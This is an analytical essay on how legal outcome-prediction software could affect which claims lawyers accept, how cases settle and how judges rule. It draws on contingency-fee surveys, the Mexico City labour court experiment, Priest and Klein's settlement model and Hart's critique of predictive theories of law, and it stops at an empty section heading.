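A lawyer has to take the cyclist's claim before a judge can rule on it. A lawyer who takes it for a share of the winnings, known as a contingency fee, invests in the case and may lose that investment.

Political scientist Herbert Kritzer surveyed about 500 contingency-fee lawyers in Wisconsin and found that, on average, they accepted 46% of the people who approached them, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Think you know lawyers?* (1997). In slides on the subject, Kritzer lists the risks these lawyers face: a case may bring in nothing or too little, require too much time and money, or take too long.

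Suppose the cyclist could win $100,000, her lawyer would keep 40% of it, and the case would cost the lawyer $10,000 in time and expenses. ("Winning" here includes a settlement for about the same amount, since the lawyer earns the fee either way.) The lawyer breaks even when the chance of winning is

$$p^* = \frac{C}{fD}$$

where $C$ is the cost, $f$ is the lawyer's share and $D$ is the amount at stake. For the cyclist, that is 10,000 divided by 40,000, or 25%.

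Malpractice lawyers appear to reason in much the same way. Shepherd (2014), in *Uncovering the Silent Victims of the American Medical Liability System*, surveyed lawyers who represent injured patients. More than half would not take a case with expected damages below $250,000, even if they were almost certain to win. When winning was less certain, most wanted at least $500,000. Under the formula, the minimum damages also double when the chance of winning falls from near certainty to one half. Over three quarters of the lawyers rejected more than 90% of the cases they screened, mainly because the damages were too low or the expenses too high. A better estimate of the chance of winning would not have changed many of those decisions.

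A litigation funder makes a similar calculation when it invests its own money. In *Litigation Outcome Prediction, Access to Justice, and Legal Endogeneity*, Alexander (2023) lists funders and legal-costs insurers among the businesses that have invested in outcome prediction. She also describes how Morgan & Morgan, a very large American injury firm, analyses data on past settlements and court proceedings to decide how to prepare its cases.

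Lawyers who rely on software for the chance of winning still use the same formula, but their mistakes become more alike. Suppose lawyers take an unfamiliar claim only if they put its chance above 25%, and their own guesses average 15% and typically vary by ten points either way. About one lawyer in six would take the case, and the others could learn from the result. If they all accept the same software's estimate of 15%, nobody takes it. Overconfidence, which the software is meant to correct, also brings some untested claims to court.

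The software's estimates of a plaintiff's chance of success may also be too low for choosing cases. Lera and colleagues had to count many private settlements as losses for the plaintiff, but a lawyer who collects a fee from such a settlement would call it a success. A lawyer who treated the predicted chance of losing as the chance of earning nothing would turn away some clients whose cases would have paid.

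### Claims that never reach a court

Suppose injured people ask lawyers to sue the makers of delivery-routing software that sets drivers impossible schedules. Lawyers would win 40% of these claims if they filed them. But the only relevant cases in the predictor's data are loosely similar claims that mostly failed, so it estimates a 15% chance of winning. Lawyers decline any claim with an estimate under 25%, so they turn these down.

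Nobody files a case, so there are no new rulings to train on and retraining doesn't improve the forecast. It could still be 15% ten years later, even though no judge has ever seen the forecast. In the court model of the previous section, by contrast, a wrong forecast improved with each retraining as long as judges gave some weight to their own view.

Predictors can't learn from disputes that were never filed or that settled, because those disputes produced no ruling. A calibration check won't reveal the problem either, because only claims that scored at least 25% have results.

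Retraining corrects overestimates. If the predictor gave a 40% chance to claims that succeed 15% of the time, lawyers would file them and mostly lose, and retraining on those losses would lower the forecast. Over time, the predictor's remaining errors about new kinds of claim are therefore mostly underestimates.

Fifty test cases would be enough to expose the error. Lawyers would expect to win about 20 of them, though the number would usually vary between 13 and 27 by chance. If the true rate were 15%, they would expect seven or eight wins, and 20 would be almost impossible.

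The software also has to give the new cases enough weight. If it pools them with 50 older cases that succeeded 15% of the time, the new forecast is 27.5%, just above the lawyers' cut-off. If it pools them with 100 such cases, the forecast is about 23% and lawyers still decline the claims. The developer may have to treat the new claims as a separate group.

It is less clear who would pay for the test. With the cyclist's figures, fifty cases cost $500,000 and 20 wins bring in $800,000 in fees, a profit of $300,000. But a lawyer who believes the forecast expects only $300,000 in fees, and so a loss of $200,000. Even a lawyer who suspects the forecast is wrong has a reason to wait for another firm to run the test, because everyone can use the result.

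### Alexander's argument and the case of Elisa B.

Alexander argues that prediction software could shut some people out of court even if it works as intended. It bases its forecasts on past outcomes, so it will tend to give a low score to a claim unlike any that has won before. Lawyers who need to make a profit will use the scores to choose clients and will prefer claims with predictable results, much as insurers avoid the worst risks. Many people cannot pursue a difficult claim without a lawyer, so those with novel or unpopular claims may in effect lose access to the courts, even if the software helps more people overall.

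She expects the people with the least power to suffer most. One of her examples is a tenant with an old criminal record who is fighting an eviction. The record may hurt the tenant's chances, as the software predicts, but a creative lawyer might see something in the case that the score doesn't reflect.

Her main example is the Supreme Court of California's *Elisa B. v. Superior Court* (2005). Elisa and Emily were a couple who had children using the same sperm donor. Elisa gave birth to a son and Emily to twins, one of whom had Down's syndrome. Elisa supported the household while Emily stayed at home. After they separated, Elisa paid towards the twins' support for a time and then stopped. The trial court ordered her to pay $1,815 a month, but the Court of Appeal told it to dismiss the case. The appeal judges thought Elisa was not the twins' parent, because the state's Supreme Court had once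 written that a child can have only one natural mother.

The Supreme Court disagreed. It explained that it had made that statement in a surrogacy dispute in which a child might have ended up with three parents, and had not considered whether both of a child's parents could be women. California law presumed that a man was a child's father if he took the child into his home and openly treated the child as his own. The court applied the same rule to Elisa and found that she was the twins' parent.

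Alexander imagines Emily asking a private lawyer for help and the software giving her claim a very low score. In the actual case, nobody turned Emily away. She did not need to find a lawyer because the county's District Attorney filed the suit in June 2001. California counties have a duty to enforce child support, and Emily had applied for public aid. The case is still a good example of a claim that software might have underrated.

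A lawyer would also have found the case hard to predict when it began in 2001, because the Supreme Court relied partly on decisions from 2002 and 2003. In one of them, the court accepted as a presumed father a man who admitted he was not the biological father.

Part of Alexander's argument is now dated. She doubted that software could have reached the court's result, because machine learning was poor at reasoning by analogy, and she cited work from 2021 and earlier. Language models have since become much better at comparing cases with different facts. But predicting the result still requires guessing which analogy the judges will accept, and in *Elisa B.* the Court of Appeal and the Supreme Court chose different ones.

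The argument holds even if the software is accurate. If a claim has a 40% chance of winning but the software forecasts 15%, a better forecast would lead a lawyer to file it. If the true chance is 15%, lawyers would decline the claim even with a perfect forecast, and the roughly one in seven such claimants who would have won get nothing. Declining makes financial sense for each lawyer, but it may be bad for the law, which develops partly through unlikely cases that win.

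### Employment lawyers who made the same choice without software

Alexander's evidence that lawyers behave this way predates wide use of the software. For *Post-Racial Hydraulics* (2016), Alexander, Eigen and Rich interviewed fifteen senior employment lawyers, some representing workers and others employers. The lawyers described a shift from discrimination claims to claims for unpaid wages and overtime. One called discrimination cases "basically unwinnable in most federal circuits". To win a discrimination case, a worker usually has to prove the employer's intent, whereas a wage claim can often rest on the employer's own time and payroll records.

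Some lawyers turned away clients with discrimination claims and took on different clients with wage claims. Others listened to a client's account of discrimination, asked to see a payslip, and brought a wage claim for the same person. Both groups were predicting results from past cases, as the software does, but they used experience and intuition.

The federal filing figures broadly fit this account. Employment discrimination cases fell from 23,392 in 1997 to 15,108 in 2013, while wage cases rose from 1,490 to 7,266. But both rose between 2007 and 2012, discrimination cases from 13,006 to 16,812 and wage cases from 7,159 to 7,959. Other things also affected the totals, including court decisions that made discrimination class actions harder to bring and thousands of wage suits against the owner of a single chain of shops.

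The interviews can't show how common the change was, because the researchers chose lawyers who had handled both kinds of claim, in places where wage cases seemed to be replacing discrimination cases. The researchers say their method cannot measure the size of the effect. In 2023 Alexander wrote that even people with good discrimination claims had been unable to find lawyers. The 2016 article more cautiously suggests that many such claims never reach court, but says little is known about what happens to the people whom lawyers turn away.

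Some people whom lawyers turn down sue without one. In a study of federal employment discrimination cases, one plaintiff in five had no lawyer, and courts were almost three times as likely to dismiss those plaintiffs' cases. Alexander and colleagues, who cite the study, warn that these cases may also have been weaker on the merits.

Cases that people bring without a lawyer could mislead a predictor in a different way from missing outcomes. Suppose lawyers would win 40% of claims about routing software, but people who sue alone win only 15%. If the predictor forecasts 15%, lawyers refuse the claims, some clients sue alone, and they win 15% of the time. The forecast is then self-fulfilling, and retraining on these results appears to confirm it. A predictor that took account of whether the plaintiff had a lawyer could avoid part of this error, but it would still have no routing-software claims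 brought by lawyers to learn from.

### How forecasts could bring more claims to court

Alexander acknowledges that the software might also lead lawyers to take a wider range of cases. The lawyers in her earlier study were already pessimistic. If a lawyer thinks a discrimination case is hopeless and the software gives it a 35% chance, the forecast could persuade the lawyer to take it. Lawyers who spend less time on losing cases also have more time for better ones.

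Having many safe cases makes it easier for a lawyer to accept a claim that is worth bringing on average but might lose, such as one with a forecast of 40%. It doesn't make a claim below the break-even forecast profitable. In the cyclist's example, a case with a 90% chance of winning brings an average profit of $26,000, which would cover the average loss on six cases with a 15% chance, but a lawyer who cares only about profit would still refuse the six. Alexander suggests that litigation funders might pay for riskier choices, but a funder that believes the same forecast has the same reason to refuse.

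Predictors might also draw attention to neglected claims. Alexander describes Gregg Shavitz, an injury lawyer in South Florida who discovered by accident that his clients had unpaid wage claims and went on to build one of the country's busiest wage practices. Software could make such discoveries depend less on luck. It would work best where a few lawyers have already won, because it relies on the record of past cases, and it could not find a kind of claim that nobody has brought. Shavitz was also part of the growth in wage cases that, according to the 2016 study, drew lawyers away from discrimination claims, so a discovery that helps one group of clients may leave another with fewer lawyers.

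For people who can't afford a lawyer, a cheap forecast may be the only estimate they get. It could encourage someone with a good claim to file it, though Alexander points out that even a well-informed person may not manage the court's procedures alone. The forecast could also be too high for someone without a lawyer if the software learned mostly from cases where the plaintiff had one.

Lawyers' current screening of clients does not always exclude the poor. *Contingent Fees and Access to Justice* (2024) found that poor people in New York City hired contingency-fee lawyers and recovered money for injuries and property damage about as often as richer people. But in malpractice cases, according to Shepherd, lawyers disproportionately reject women, children, older people and racial minorities because their expected damages are lower. Both findings can be true, since malpractice cases are unusually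 expensive. Neither study compares novel claims with familiar ones, the comparison that matters most for Alexander's argument.

Alexander wrote in 2023 that she knew of no study of how prediction tools affect which clients lawyers accept, and she called the overall effect an open question. The surveys and interviews above don't settle it, because they didn't test the effect of prediction software. Court records alone can't settle it either, because they don't show clients whom every lawyer refused. A firm could measure part of the effect by recording every score and refusal and accepting a random sample of clients below its cut-off. Those cases would also supply some of the missing outcomes.

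### Alexander's safeguards

Alexander proposes that developers give extra weight to novel winning claims when they train their models. This would raise the scores of unusual claims, but it would also overstate the chances of some claims. Suppose 15 of 100 similar past claims succeeded and the developer counts each win four times. The forecast rises from 15% to about 41%. That is nearly right for the claims about routing software, but other claims that succeed 15% of the time would get the same forecast, and lawyers who took them would lose an average of $4,000 a case. The method also cannot raise the forecast for a kind of claim with no recorded wins.

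A developer could instead show how little evidence supports a forecast. If the 15% comes from three wins in 20 old cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 36%, even if the new claims are like the old ones. A lawyer who sees that range knows the claim may be worth bringing.

Alexander also proposes that no law firm should make a decision on the score alone. This might help the tenant with the criminal record, because someone would have to listen to her. The rule would be hard to enforce, since a lawyer can nearly always give another reason for refusing, and it wouldn't change the cost of a losing case. But even a few exceptions to the score could do a lot of good. If 1,000 people asked lawyers to bring the new kind of claim, accepting one in twenty would produce the fifty test cases. Lawyers would probably choose the strongest claims, so the results would somewhat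 overstate the other claims' chances.

Finally, she proposes that government agencies study how private lawyers use the software and bring the kinds of case those lawyers neglect. In *Elisa B.*, a public lawyer brought a novel claim. An agency doesn't depend on a fee, and it can consider the value of a clear ruling to everyone in the same position. Lawyers who work for a cause may take cases they are unlikely to win for similar reasons.

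But agencies can fill only some of the gaps. They have no power to bring many private claims, including the cyclist's, and Alexander notes that government lawyers make arguments that suit the administration they serve. An agency that chose its cases by the same scores would leave out the same people.

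## How forecasts change settlements

If a lawyer takes the cyclist's case, it may well settle, and a forecast can then influence both sides. *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984), by George Priest and Benjamin Klein, gives a standard account of why some cases don't settle. In their model, a case goes to trial when the two sides' estimates of its value differ by more than the trial costs they would save by settling.

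Suppose the cyclist claims $100,000 and a trial would cost each side $10,000. If she puts her chance of winning at 60%, she expects $60,000 from a trial less $10,000 in costs, so she won't accept less than $50,000. If the company puts her chance at 35%, it expects to lose $35,000 plus its own costs, so it won't pay more than $45,000. No sum satisfies both of them. In general, they can settle only if

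$$(p_P - p_D)\,J \le c_P + c_D$$

where $p_P$ and $p_D$ are the claimant's and the defendant's estimates of her chance, $J$ is the amount at stake, and $c_P$ and $c_D$ are their trial costs.

| Her estimate | Company's estimate | Her minimum | Company's maximum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 35% | $50,000 | $45,000 | Trial |
| 50% | 50% | $40,000 | $60,000 | Settlement near $50,000 |
| 30% | 30% | $20,000 | $40,000 | Settlement near $30,000 |

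A trial would cost the two sides $20,000 in total, a fifth of the claim, so they can settle as long as her estimate of her chance of winning is no more than 20 points above the company's. Only the gap between the estimates matters, so two sides who both say 90% can settle as easily as two who both say 10%. If both sides accept a forecast of 50%, the gap closes, and settling saves them the $20,000.

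The forecast in the last row has the same effect on the gap. But suppose it is wrong, and judges would uphold half of all claims like hers. Both sides believe the 30% and settle at about $30,000. With an accurate forecast she would have received about $50,000, and even a trial would have brought her $40,000 on average after costs. She cannot find this out, because no court rules on the claim.

If the company believed the 30% forecast but the plaintiff did not, it would offer at most $40,000 while she still wanted $50,000, so the case would go to trial and the court would rule. Courts are therefore least likely to test a wrong forecast when both sides trust it.

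### Settlement sums as training data

If the company's insurer records the $30,000 it paid as the value of the cyclist's claim and trains next year's software on such records, the new forecast is again 30% of $100,000. An audit would show that the software had predicted payments almost perfectly, but only because both sides used the forecast to set them.

When only a few claims go to trial, retraining corrects the error slowly. If 90 of every 100 such claims settle at the forecast value and judges uphold half of the other ten, the average claim brings in $32,000, so retraining raises the forecast from 30% to 32%. After five retrainings the forecast is about 38%, still 12 points too low. The arithmetic is the same as for judges who give weight $w$ to a forecast, with $w$ replaced by the share of claims that settle.

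Unequal trial costs can push the forecast further from the truth. Gans (2024), in *Demand for Artificial Intelligence in Settlement Negotiations*, assumes that the two sides split the gains from settling equally. When they agree on her chance $p$, the payment is then

$$t = pJ + \tfrac{1}{2}(c_D - c_P)$$

Suppose a trial would cost the cyclist $15,000 and the company, which employs its own lawyers, only $5,000. With a forecast of 30%, they settle at $25,000 because a trial would cost her more. If software treats this payment as a 25% chance of winning, the next settlement falls to $20,000 and the one after that to $15,000, though neither the law nor the injuries have changed. Eventually the forecast falls so low that a trial would cost her more than she could expect to win, and the company has no reason to pay her anything. A developer who knew both sides' costs could correct for them, but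 payment records don't usually include them.

Lera and colleagues built a predictor that avoids this problem by not using settlement amounts, but settled cases therefore give it no information about who had the better claim.

### The experiment in Mexico City's labour court

The argument so far assumes that forecasts bring the two sides' estimates closer together. Stiglitz cites a 2025 manuscript by Benjamin Chen and Anthony Niblett, *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Algorithm*, whose experiment found that forecasts of legal outcomes narrow the gap between people's beliefs. *Information and Bargaining through Agents* (Sadka, Seira and Woodruff, 2018) tested on live court cases whether a narrower gap produces more settlements, and a 2020 revision reports what had happened to those cases about 42 months later.

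Mexico City's labour court mostly hears dismissed workers' claims for severance pay, which the law sets at a minimum of 90 days' wages. It receives more than 35,000 cases a year and finishes fewer than 30,000. About 55% of its cases settle, compared with about 80% of similar disputes in the United States. In the first phase of the experiment, workers put their chance of winning at 79% on average, and the firms' lawyers put the firms' chance at 68%. These estimates add up to 147%, although only one side can win. The researchers' software estimated the workers' chance at 41%.

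The team had trained the model on finished cases, 2,158 at first and 5,005 later. The model used details from the initial filing, such as the worker's wage, hours and length of service, to predict how the case would end and how much the worker would collect. A team member gave a one-page forecast to whoever attended the hearing from either side and spent about five minutes explaining it.

The first phase, in spring 2016, covered 636 cases at every stage of litigation, and the researchers randomly chose which ones would get a forecast. The second phase ran from October 2016 to February 2017 and covered 1,096 cases at their first hearing. This time the researchers randomly chose the days on which they handed out forecasts.

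Forecasts raised same-day settlement in the first phase from 6% to about 11%. The peer-reviewed version, *Information and bargaining through agents* (Sadka 2024), describes the effect as a near doubling. But in the second phase settlement rose only from about 16% to 20%, a difference that could be due to chance. The results differ greatly depending on whether the worker was at the hearing. The table combines both phases, and its settlement rates with a forecast are the rates without one plus the forecast's estimated effect.

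| Share of cases settled | No forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Same day, worker present | 23% | 38% |
| Same day, worker absent | 11% | 13% |
| After 42 months, worker present | 50% | 58% |
| After 42 months, worker absent | 44% | 42% |

A forecast raised the same-day settlement rate by 15 percentage points when the worker was present, but it had almost no effect, that day or later, when only the worker's lawyer was there. Sadka and colleagues conclude that lawyers did not pass the forecast on to their clients. They point out that a lawyer with thirty or more open cases can risk losing some of them while waiting for a large award, whereas a dismissed worker has one case and needs the money now. Nearly all the effect came from workers with private lawyers, who typically charged a fee to file the case and took 30% of what the worker collected. The Priest and Klein condition treats the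 claimant as a single person, but here the client and the lawyer wanted different things.

Workers chose whether to attend, so those who came might have been readier to settle. The researchers checked this using the time of the hearing, which the court assigned at random and which affected attendance, and the result held. They also gave some parties a leaflet that advertised the court's free conciliators but contained no forecast, and it had no effect. In the first phase, the researchers explain on VoxDev, a website about development economics, they also asked one group to talk to a conciliator before the hearing. Same-day settlement in that group rose by the same five points as in the group with forecasts, so in this court a forecast worked no better than a conversation with a conciliator.

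The lasting effect is less certain than the immediate one. In the Oxford podcast *Bargaining through Agents* (CSAE, 2025), Seira says that the effect stayed constant for four years, so the forecasts caused settlements that would not otherwise have happened. The estimates for workers who attended their hearings are consistent with this, but the eight-point difference after 42 months has a p-value of 0.16, meaning that a gap at least that large would appear about one time in six if forecasts had no lasting effect. Workers attended only 18% of hearings, so this estimate rests on roughly 300 cases. When weighted by attendance, the long-run effects with and without the worker present nearly cancel out, so the experiment gives little reason to think that forecasts reduced the total number of cases left for judges.

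In a third phase, the researchers gave forecasts to dismissed workers who had come to the court for information but had not yet filed a case. Two months later, about 45% of them had settled, compared with 39% of workers without a forecast. Those given a forecast were also about seven percentage points less likely to report that they had stopped paying for a basic service or run short of money for food. The forecast only slightly lowered workers' average estimate of their chance of winning, from 89% to about 83%. That small change may have been enough to persuade some workers to settle, or the forecast may have helped in other ways, such as by giving them a figure to start bargaining from.

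### What the Mexican forecasts learned from

This software's training data already included settlement amounts. The researchers predicted the settlement payment from what workers in earlier cases had accepted, and they call it the most important number on the page. Judges had decided only 55 of the 2,158 cases in the first set, so the researchers added 241 older cases that had ended in a decision.

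One sample page listed a worker's minimum compensation under the law as 44,110 pesos and the expected compensation as 18,699. The expected figure was low partly because many firms hid assets from the court or paid wages in cash, which left workers unable to prove what they had earned. More than half of the workers who won a judgment collected nothing. Sadka and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts assume these conditions will continue, and they compare giving workers the forecasts to telling parents the true returns on a poor school. A worker who settles on that basis may be making a sensible choice, but the settlement goes into the court's files as another low payment, and software trained on those files would use it to forecast the next worker's compensation.

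Workers and firms settled within a quarter of the predicted sum in 29% of the settlements reached with a forecast and 24% of those reached without one. This is a much weaker connection than in the cyclist's example, where both sides settle at exactly the forecast value. It suggests that an error in the forecasts would fade faster than it does there, but the researchers could not observe this directly because they never retrained the software on cases that had received its forecasts.

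Hakimov (2026), in *Online Dispute Resolution*, planned an experiment with this kind of retraining. Pairs of people divide 100 points, and each person has a private fallback, the number of points they get if the pair fails to agree. Both submit a request. In one version of the experiment, if the requests total more than 100, software predicts each person's fallback from their request and uses the predictions to propose a compromise. Hakimov's team trained this software on people who had bargained without it, and intended to train a second version on people who had bargained with it. The difference could matter because people who expect the software to discount their requests have a reason to ask for more. Retrained software would then discount requests further, and people might respond by asking for even more.

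The team never did the retraining. In July 2026 it updated its registration to say that requests with and without the software did not differ significantly, so retraining would have changed little. The team tested a more aggressive correction instead. If someone asks for 70 points and the software predicts a fallback of 50, the original version replaces the request with 50 and the new one replaces it with 40. The registry entry lists no paper or public data yet.

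People did not inflate their requests, which is mildly reassuring, but they played only four rounds for two pence a point and were not bargaining over a forecast of a court's decision. An insurer that negotiates thousands of claims has far more opportunity to learn how the software responds and a much stronger reason to exploit it.

### Who would pay for a forecast

The Mexican researchers gave the same forecast to both sides for free. Gans asks who would buy a forecast from a private seller. In his model the forecast is always right, the buyer can prove what it was, and each side knows whether the other has bought one.

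Under these assumptions, nobody can keep a bad forecast secret. If the cyclist bought a forecast that she would win, she would show it to the company. If she bought a forecast and said nothing, the company would conclude that she was going to lose and would refuse to pay. Both sides therefore end up with the same information, whoever bought it.

If the cyclist and the company already agree on her chances, a forecast is worth nothing to them jointly, because they would settle anyway. But being able to buy one can still change the settlement amount. Suppose both put her chance of winning at 50%, and a trial would cost her $10,000 and the company $20,000. If no forecast were for sale, they would settle at $55,000. If the company bought a forecast, it would pay her $105,000 when the forecast favoured her and nothing when it didn't, an average of $52,500. The company would therefore gain by buying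 a forecast for $1,000. Because both sides know this, they settle at $53,000 without buying the forecast, and the cyclist gets $2,000 less than if none were for sale.

In the model, two sides that disagree about the likely outcome do buy forecasts. Suppose they put her chance of winning at 60% and 35%, and a trial would cost each of them $10,000. Each expects the forecast to prove it right and save it the cost of a trial, so each would pay up to $10,000. But each would rather the other paid, and Gans leaves open what happens when their costs are equal. If the costs differ enough, the seller can set a price that only the side with the higher costs will accept. That side buys the forecast and the case settles.

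The model applies poorly to forecasts from an ordinary chatbot. The company can't see whether the cyclist has asked one, so it can infer very little from her silence. She can also ask several chatbots and show the company only the most favourable answer, and the company can do the same. Gans argues that his main results would still hold with imperfect forecasts, but he concedes that the two sides would then be uncertain about each other's beliefs. Since the best independent test on ordinary civil cases found 61% accuracy, each side would have good reason to dismiss a forecast the other had chosen. A forecast that the court gives to both sides avoids this problem.

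Settlement also depends on who pays the legal costs. Each side pays its own under the American rule, while the loser pays both sides' costs under the English rule. Optimistic sides find it harder to settle under the English rule because each expects the other to lose and pay. In the example, with total costs of $20,000, the sides can settle under the English rule only if their estimates are within about 17 points of each other, compared with 20 under the American rule. Gans reaches the same conclusion, although his printed formula has a sign error that implies two sides who both estimate 60% could not settle.

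When a trial is likely under either rule, his formulas show that a forecast can be worth more to one side under the English rule, although he claims it is worth less to both. For the sides at 60% and 35%, the English rule lowers the forecast's value to the company from $10,000 to $3,500 but raises its value to the cyclist from $10,000 to $14,000.

### Disagreements that a forecast cannot resolve

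Gans cites Anthony Niblett and Albert Yoon's *AI and the Nature of Disagreement* (2024) for the view that AI could resolve some important disagreements. It can probably help most with disagreements about how courts treat facts that both sides already know. For example, if both sides know the cyclist had no lights but disagree about how much that hurts her claim, past rulings can help answer the question.

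Software helps much less when one side knows something that the other doesn't. Suppose the van's driver was looking at his phone and only the company knows. The software gives both sides the same 30%, which the company knows is too low. The company will gladly settle at $30,000, while the cyclist, who trusts the forecast, may stop looking for the evidence that would have won her the case. Gans's model leaves out this kind of private knowledge.

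Courts can also help parties predict results by naming the judges earlier. The federal appeals court for the District of Columbia (the D.C. Circuit) generally names the three-judge panel about two months before argument, while some other circuits wait until the morning of the argument. Stiglitz, citing a 2007 article by Samuel Jordan, explains that the D.C. Circuit hoped early announcement would lead to settlements and reduce its caseload. Judge Edwards of that court said that some parties might settle "to avoid certain panels", though he disputed that the choice of judges affects the result.

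The court's hopes are not evidence that more appeals settled, and the Priest and Klein condition gives a reason to doubt that they did. If both sides think the judges favour the claimant and raise their estimates of the claimant's chances by 15 points, from 60% and 35% to 75% and 50%, the gap between them is still 25 points. Announcing the panel makes settlement easier only if it brings the estimates closer together, or if one side fears the panel enough to pay extra to avoid it.

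### Which cases still reach a judge

Priest and Klein's model also predicts which disputes go to trial. Suppose each side slightly overestimates how much the evidence favours it. In an evenly balanced case, the claimant might put her chance of winning at 69% while the defendant puts it at 31%. With a gap of 38 points and the cyclist's costs, they would go to trial. In a very strong case, the same misreadings might produce estimates of 99% and 93%, and they would settle. The cases that go to trial are therefore mostly close ones, and claimants win about half of them.

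The win rate at trial can stay near 50% even when the law changes. If a new statute makes claims easier to win, the sides should settle the claims that have become strong and go to trial over weaker ones that have become close. A predictor based only on win rates would miss the change, but one that compared the facts of tried cases could detect that weaker claims were now winning.

The 50% figure holds only if both sides have about the same amount at stake and are about equally good at predicting the result, and often one of these conditions fails. A company that fears a hundred similar claims has more to lose from a ruling than the cyclist has to gain, so it may settle the close cases and try only those it expects to win. Steven Shavell showed in 1996 that when one side has private information, claimants can win any share of the cases that go to trial.

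Testing the hypothesis is also difficult because, as Stiglitz points out, a 50% win rate could come from cases that were all uncertain or from an even mixture of sure winners and sure losers. He used his Supreme Court model to estimate the chances in advance for the 2024 term. Most of the forecasts were a little above 50%, and few cases looked like sure losers. He takes this as broad support for Priest and Klein, after allowing for the Court's habit of choosing cases it expects to reverse. But a model with little information about the cases would also make few extreme forecasts, so the forecasts may overstate how uncertain the litigants were.

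Software trained only on court rulings can misjudge claims that usually settle, even if every ruling is correct. Imagine 100 claims for $100,000 each, with identical details in their court files. Sixty have a reliable witness the files don't mention, and would win 90% of the time. The other forty depend on disputed evidence and would win 40% of the time, so the average chance across all 100 is 70%. Both sides in the first group know how good the witness is, so they settle, and only the disputed claims reach a judge. Software trained on those rulings gives all 100 claims a 40% chance. An experienced lawyer with a reliable witness would ignore that forecast, but a claimant without a lawyer might accept $40,000 for a claim worth $90,000.

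The bias can also be in the opposite direction. At the 42-month check in Mexico City, the court had ruled in 33% of the cases without a forecast and 25% of those with one. Nearly all of the difference was in cases that the worker lost. Workers therefore won 23% of the rulings in cases with a forecast, compared with 19% in cases without one, so software trained on the rulings from cases with forecasts would be slightly too optimistic about workers' chances in court. These are raw totals, and the group with forecasts contained more cases from the second phase, so the forecasts may explain only part of the difference.

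Workers who would have lost in court were much better off settling early for a modest payment, and each settlement left the court with one case fewer in its backlog. The average amount that workers received did not change significantly, and the researchers suggest that a few may have given up larger awards. But each settlement also deprives people with later claims of a ruling that could have become a precedent and, more immediately, of a data point that could have corrected the forecast they will bargain over.

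A court could estimate how some settled cases would have been decided by asking retired judges how they would have ruled on a random sample of the files. It could then compare their answers with the forecasts. This would cost money, and the file of a case that settled early may not contain enough evidence to decide it. The comparison would still show whether settlement payments in a class of claims had drifted far from what judges would award.

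Stiglitz suggests that the system might partly correct itself. As more cases settle, the software has fewer rulings to learn from and its forecasts get worse. Parties then misjudge their chances, and more of them go to court, where judges produce new rulings. In Priest and Klein's model, however, mistakes lead to trials only when the two sides make different mistakes. If the cyclist and the company each relied on their own lawyer's guess, their estimates would sometimes differ by more than 20 points and they would go to court. If both rely on the same software, they share its errors and settle, even when its forecasts are poor.

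## What judges do with forecasts of their own rulings

If the cyclist and the company don't settle, their case goes to a judge, who may have the same software. The parties use it to predict what someone else will do, but it isn't obvious what the judge could learn from a prediction of her own decision.

### Why a judge cannot simply predict

In *The Path of the Law* (1897), Holmes offered his definition of law as practical advice. People hire lawyers to find out when a court will make them pay damages or send them to prison. To see the law clearly, he suggested, a lawyer should take the view of a "bad man" who doesn't care about right and wrong but wants to avoid sanctions. For such a person, the law is "prophecies of what the courts will do in fact, and nothing more pretentious". The company's insurer looks at the cyclist's claim in much the same way.

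The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that a judge can't treat statements of law as predictions of what courts will do. Suppose a company asks a judge to dismiss a claim, and "the law requires dismissal" means only "the court will dismiss". For the judge, who is the court, that means "I will dismiss". But she is asking what the law requires in order to decide, and until she decides, she doesn't know what she will do. Someone else's forecast doesn't help, because people expecting her to dismiss the claim is not a reason to dismiss it. If she treated it as one, any forecast would come true and none of her rulings could be legally wrong, yet judges do make legal mistakes, which appeal courts correct.

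Hart also pointed out that outsiders can predict rulings largely because judges treat the law as a standard to follow. He compared a judge to the scorer in a game. Spectators can usually predict what the scorer will record because the scorer is trying to apply the scoring rule. A scorer whose only rule was "the score is whatever I say it is" would have no way to decide whether a ball had crossed the line.

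This doesn't refute Holmes's advice to lawyers, who don't decide the cases they predict. A trial judge can also predict what an appeal court will do, since other people make that decision, but the judges of the highest court have no higher court to predict.

### What she can learn from her colleagues

A forecast may still help a judge if she reads it as evidence of how her colleagues treat similar cases. They know the law too, so their agreement suggests that they have found the right answer. Suppose she learns that 80% of them would dismiss a claim like the cyclist's. If she has ten colleagues who each reach the right answer 60% of the time, independently of one another, and she has no view of her own yet, then eight votes to two put the odds that dismissal is right at

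$$\left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{8-2} \approx 11.4 \text{ to } 1$$

or about 92%. But suppose the eight simply followed a forecast that is itself right 60% of the time, while the other two made up their own minds. The eight votes then count as one opinion against two, and the chance that dismissal is right drops to 40%. The more that judges follow forecasts, the less their agreement shows about the law.

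The 80% also leaves out her colleagues' reasons. They may be following an appeal ruling that settles the point, in which case she should read that ruling, and the percentage adds little. Or most of the earlier claimants may have had no lawyer and missed an argument that the cyclist's lawyer is making, so the percentage is a poor guide to this claim. A sensible judge would use the 80% as a reason to find out whether, and why, so many colleagues disagree with her. A figure for her own record, such as "you dismiss 80% of these claims", is even weaker evidence, because it describes her habits and can't show whether they are right.

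Fairness can give a judge a separate reason to follow her colleagues. If the law lets her award anything from $40,000 to $60,000 for a cyclist's pain, her colleagues' average matters, since two people with the same injury shouldn't receive different sums because they had different judges. This argument is much weaker when the question is whether the cyclist has a legal claim. If earlier judges wrongly dismissed valid claims, dismissing the cyclist's would treat her like the earlier plaintiffs but would still be a mistake.

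Frank Pasquale and Glyn Cashwell object to prediction more generally in *Prediction, Persuasion, and the Jurisprudence of Behaviourism* (2018). They criticise software that links the words in a case file to the result, because it treats a judgment as a response to a stimulus and gives the losing side no reasoning to challenge. In *Law as Computation in the Era of Artificial Legal Intelligence* (2018), Mireille Hildebrandt accepts that machine learning may predict rulings well, but she distinguishes simulating a legal judgment from making one. She argues that law depends on people being able to contest how others interpret it, and that a model trained on past rulings repeats old interpretations.

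Both articles came before language models that can write a legal argument to go with a forecast. Such an argument may not explain where the forecast came from. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research showing that a language model's explanation need not match how it reached its answer. A judge can still assess the argument on its merits, as she would a lawyer's, but if it persuades her, the forecast has added nothing to her reasons.

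### Four ways a forecast can change a ruling

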